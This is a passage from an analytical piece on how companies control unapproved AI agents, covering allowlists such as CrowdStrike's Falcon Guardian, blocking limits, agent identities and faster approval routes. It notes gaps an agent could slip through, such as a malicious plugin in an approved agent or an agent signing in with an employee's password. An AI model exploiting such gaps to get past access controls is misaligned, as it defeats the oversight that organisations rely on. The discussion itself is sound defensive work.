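A security team could reasonably object that it will never have a complete list, because employees can start an agent in minutes and reviewing one takes longer. At 15 minutes each, the customer's 17,700 unapproved agents would take 4,425 hours to review, about two and a half years of full-time work for one person. Grouping identical installations would save much of that time, but employees would keep adding new agents.

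To control unapproved agents, CrowdStrike lets administrators list the agents allowed to run on managed devices, and Falcon Guardian blocks the rest, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian to police AI agents at the endpoint* (2026). Employees must get an agent listed before they can use it, so an omission is more likely to cause inconvenience than harm, as with OpenClaw's allowlist of settings.

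The reply is persuasive where software can recognise the agent, but Guardian's controls apply only to supported types of agent on managed devices. Permitting a type permits every copy of it, so a company that approves Claude Code also permits a developer's copy with a malicious plugin and the keys to the customer database. Blocking an agent on company laptops doesn't affect one running inside a project tracker.

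A company can cover more of these cases by refusing access at the asset. If its payroll system accepts only listed agents, the company doesn't need to find the thousands of others to keep them out of payroll, wherever they run. But the system has to distinguish agents from employees, and CrowdStrike itself describes agents' behaviour as indistinguishable from legitimate user activity. An agent that can sign in with an employee's password will still get in. For refusal to work, the company has to give agents separate identities and stop them from using employees' logins. Only about a third of the companies in Postman's survey have given separate identities to all their agents.

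Strict blocking can also discourage experiments, and CrowdStrike reports that many organisations have told their security teams not to block AI tools in general for that reason. An employee who has to wait three weeks for approval may move the work to a personal laptop, where the company can't see it. A faster route for low-risk agents would help. For example, the company could automatically approve any agent that uses only test data, with its own identity and a 30-day expiry date, and keep the slower reviews for agents that need payroll, customer records or permission to write to clients.
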